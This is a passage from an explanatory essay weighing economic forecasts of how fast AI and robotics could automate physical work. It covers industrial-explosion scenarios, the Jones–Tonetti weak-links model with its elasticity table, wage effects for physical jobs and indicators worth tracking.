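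Suppose programming takes a quarter of the time in a robot project, and the rest is spent building the robot, recording demonstrations and testing. By Amdahl's law, instant code would make the project only 1.33 times as fast. The gain would be larger if better simulators replaced some of the recordings and tests. That is more likely for walking than for handling objects, because the gap between simulation and reality is smaller for walking.

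### The industrial explosion

A much larger effect is possible if robots help to make robots. Hadshar and Davidson (2025), in *The industrial explosion*, published by the research organisation Forethought, point out that an AI can't quickly transform the world just by being clever, because somebody or something has to do the physical work. They therefore expect physical automation to start later than the automation of thinking, and to go through three stages:

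1. **AI-directed human labour.** AI tells people what to do and how to do it. Hadshar and Davidson think this could increase physical output tenfold within a few years.
2. **Autonomous robot factories.** Robots replace the human workers, including those who make robots.
3. **Atomically precise manufacturing.** Very small machines build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves.

If "a few years" means five, a tenfold increase requires output to grow by 58% a year. The estimate depends partly on how much better the best workers are than average ones, since AI instructions might bring everybody closer to the best. A reader's comment on *The industrial explosion* relays David Manheim's objection that the estimate relies too heavily on a bell curve of worker quality. If a few workers are many times better than the rest, AI instructions could achieve even more.

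That objection matters only if people can learn the skill from instructions. In the 2025 laboratory trial, AI gave novices no clear advantage on the central tasks, and a tenfold gain would require far better results.

Robots that build robots could produce exponential growth. If people build 1,000 robots a year, there are 10,000 after ten years. If we instead start with 1,000 robots and each builds one more every year, there are about a million after ten years (1,000 × 2¹⁰).

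This works only if robots do all of the work. If people still do a tenth of the work on each robot, and the number of people stays the same, output can rise to at most ten times what those people could make by themselves, however many robots are added.

The time it takes to build factories can also limit growth. Körding and Marinescu note in *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy* that manufacturing construction projects worth over $100 million take 25.6 months on average. If the number of robots could double only as fast as new factories were built, there would be 26 times as many robots after ten years, compared with 1,024 times as many if the number doubled every year. AI-directed builders might work faster, but they would still have to wait for concrete to set and for suppliers to deliver the machines.

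In Forethought's podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the case for output eventually doubling every week and the natural resources that could limit it. At that rate, output would grow a million-fold in 20 weeks, so a shortage of materials or energy would probably stop the growth within months.

Hadshar and Davidson use the speed at which living things multiply as an upper limit for machines. A reader questioned this, arguing that evolution had no reason to find the fastest possible design and that an advanced AI might improve on it. The criticism is fair, but we can't infer from how quickly bacteria copy themselves when engineers will be able to build machines that do the same.

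### Weak links and Baumol's cost disease

Inputs are complements when more of one is of little use without more of the others. A builder with twice as many roof tiles but the same number of roofers will not finish many more roofs. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calls the scarcest tasks "weak links" because they limit total output however plentiful everything else becomes.

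A related effect is Baumol's cost disease. When some work becomes much more productive, the work that doesn't improve takes up a growing share of costs. Suppose a machine needs $50 of design work and $50 of assembly. If AI makes the design free, the machine costs $50, all of it for assembly, and better design software can't reduce the design cost any further. Assembly may even become more expensive, because employers have to match what their workers could earn in more productive jobs.

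Jones and Tonetti calculate what happens if some tasks become infinitely productive and the inputs to all other tasks stay the same:

new output / old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here s is the share of costs that those tasks used to make up, and σ is again the elasticity of substitution, or how easily one input can replace another. If a task that makes up 5% of costs becomes free and σ is 0.5, output rises by about 5%. The table also shows the gain from automating all of today's software work, which is about 2% of US GDP, and half of all paid labour, which is about a third:

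| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | 5% of costs | Software, 2% of GDP | Half of all labour, a third of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.2% | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 2.0% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 17% | 6.2% | 238% |
| 1 | Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited |

At σ = 0.5, the formula is Amdahl's law with shares of cost in place of shares of time. At σ = 1, the gain is unlimited because enough of the free input can make up for a shortage of any other input. This is implausible for software, because more code can't replace a physical input such as a roof.

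The formula doesn't count any other work that people could do once AI takes over their tasks. If the people who did the 5% task moved to the other tasks and did them equally well, output would rise by roughly another 5%.

Jones and Tonetti prefer a value of 0.3 for σ. Studies of how easily machines replace workers mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7, which Jones and Tonetti treat as upper limits for σ. Computers' share of US business income rose to 4.3% around 2000 but has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses would probably have bought so much more of it that its share rose.

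History also suggests that automating new tasks matters more than improving machines at the tasks they already do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the US would have missed at least 87% of its productivity growth after 1950 if businesses had automated no new tasks from then on, even if their existing kinds of machines had kept improving. They asked ChatGPT to work out when machines took over each task, which they admit is a "heroic measurement". With a σ of 0.1 instead of 0.3, the figure falls to 57%.

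Their forecasts depend on how fast machines improve. If AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. In the equations, income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some of the essential tasks.

Even a few tasks that still need people can greatly limit output. If 95% of tasks became infinitely productive and people still had to do the other 5%, output would rise about 3.6-fold, assuming an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.3. After that, output could grow only as fast as people became more productive at the remaining tasks. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) therefore expects faster growth only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, the tasks that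 limit output.

### Why the forecasts differ so much

Both sides think growth could become explosive once machines can do everything, so they disagree mainly about how long the last tasks will take to automate. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post about a talk by Jones, predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 because its author expects earlier automation.

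Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, suggests several ways the weak-links model may be too pessimistic. In the model, new ideas improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would aim their research at whatever was holding them back. If poor robot hands were the last obstacle to a huge market, many more engineers would work on hands. This objection is strong for manufacturing but weaker where the obstacle is time, as with a growing season or a clinical trial.

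Coey also suggests counting AI agents as digital workers, whose numbers can grow much faster than the human population. Such growth would end a shortage of programmers but not of roofers, unless the agents also had robot bodies.

His most important objection may be that Jones and Tonetti assume either a person or a machine does each task. In practice, AI might make people better at the tasks that limit output, as Hadshar and Davidson expect in their first stage. Jones and Tonetti assume that people become only 0.5% more productive each year at the tasks they still do, a figure they chose by judgement. At that rate a tenfold improvement takes about 460 years, while Hadshar and Davidson expect a tenfold rise in physical output within a few years. We could therefore judge much better which forecast to believe by measuring how much AI instructions help builders, mechanics and nurses.

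*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that such forecasts are also sensitive to how fast computing power grows. In its example, computing power grows by about 22% a year, and machines can do a kind of work once there is enough computing power for it. They take over mental work after about 11.5 years and physical work after about 92. That 80-year gap implies that physical work needs about 10 million times as much computing power. If computing power doubled every year instead, the gap would be only 23 years. The example illustrates a long delay, but it isn't evidence that the delay will be that long.

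### Wages and hiring in physical jobs

If AI does everything around a physical task but not the task itself, the people who do that task become more valuable. Jones and Tonetti include rewiring a renovated building among the tasks that people seem likely to do for at least several decades. Electricians are also a bottleneck for AI companies, because a data centre full of chips earns nothing until someone connects the power. Its owner can therefore afford to pay electricians well.

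However, office workers who lose their jobs may compete for physical ones. *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Körding and Marinescu, 2025) models both effects. It divides work into "intelligence" tasks, which people can do remotely, and physical tasks, which someone must do in person. By this definition, surgery and classroom teaching are physical, although both take a lot of thought.

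If the amount of machinery for physical work stays the same, their equations imply that

new wage / old wage = (Y / B)^(1/σ)

Y is new output divided by old output, and B is the new share of workers in physical jobs divided by the old share. Körding and Marinescu set σ at 0.6, based on how easily machines and workers replace each other in US manufacturing.

By one measure, about 30% of US workers have physical jobs. Suppose AI raises output by 10%. If the share of workers in physical jobs rises to 31.5%, wages go up by 8%. If it rises to 36%, wages fall by more than 13%, because too many people have to share the same tools, vehicles and workshops. Wages stay the same if the share rises to 33%, a 10% increase that matches the growth in output.

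In Körding and Marinescu's main simulation, wages rise and then fall as AI takes over more of the intelligence tasks. The fall is steeper if customers readily accept virtual products in place of physical ones, such as an online course instead of a classroom course. But if the supply of AI doubles every six months during automation, wages keep rising and then level off. The risk of a fall therefore depends on several uncertain numbers, and investing in more equipment for physical workers would reduce it.

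In the model, people can move freely between the two kinds of work and earn the same in both. But training an electrician takes years, so pay in the skilled trades could rise well above office pay before enough newcomers arrive to bring it down. Newcomers would compete much sooner for jobs that need little training, such as packing or cleaning.

Early evidence shows little sign of displacement on the scale that would push wages down. Körding and Marinescu cite a 2025 study of Danish records by Humlum and Vestergaard, which found that firms' adoption of AI chatbots had no effect on employment. Workers who used the chatbots saved only about 3% of their time. Chatbots are much less capable than the coding agents of 2026, so the study provides little evidence about future displacement. Anthropic found slower hiring of young people in exposed US occupations, which could be an early sign of displacement,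 but its data don't show whether those people went into physical jobs.

Electricians' pay would be hard to interpret by itself, because data-centre construction raises demand for electricians whether or not AI displaces office workers. If pay also rose faster than average for plumbers who repair homes, that would be better evidence that physical work in general had become the bottleneck. If more former office workers trained for these trades, that would suggest the advantage may not last.

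### What to watch

Some measurements could show which side is right well before physical work is fully automated. The thresholds in this table are rough judgements:

| Measurement | Sign that physical work is catching up | Sign that it remains the bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Robots made each year | Output keeps doubling every year or two after reaching millions, with less human work per robot | Growth slows once robots have filled the easiest jobs |
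| Cost of an hour of robot work | Falls by 20% or more a year | Falls by 3–5% a year |
| Time from finished design to working machine | Falls nearly as fast as design time | Design takes days, but building and testing still take months or years |

Rapid growth in robot production is weak evidence of an industrial explosion while the numbers are small, because a start-up can go from making 100 robots to 1,000 with ordinary factory workers. The amount of human work needed to build each robot is more informative. If it stays the same, robots are not yet making robots in the way an industrial explosion requires.

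RethinkX's *The disruption of labour by humanoid robots* predicts that an hour of robot work will cost less than $1 before 2035 and less than 10 cents before 2045. Its example is a robot that costs $200,000 over its lifetime and works for 20,000 hours, or $10 an hour. Starting from $10 in 2026, the cost would have to fall by about 23% a year to reach $1 by 2035. If it fell by 3% a year, the rate behind Anthropic's 40-year projection, it would still be about $7.60 in 2035.

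Past robot prices are closer to the slow case. According to figures that Körding and Marinescu cite, the average industrial robot cost over $100,000 in 1995 and about $20,000 in 2025, adjusted for inflation. The price fell by a little over 5% a year, and the decline has been slowing. The figures come from a 2021 source, so those for the last few years are projections.

The time from design to working machine may be the earliest of these signs. If AI can make human workers much more productive, construction and manufacturing should take less time even before there are many robots. If large factories still take about two years to build after AI has been directing the work for some time, the first stage of the industrial explosion is probably not happening as fast as Hadshar and Davidson expect.
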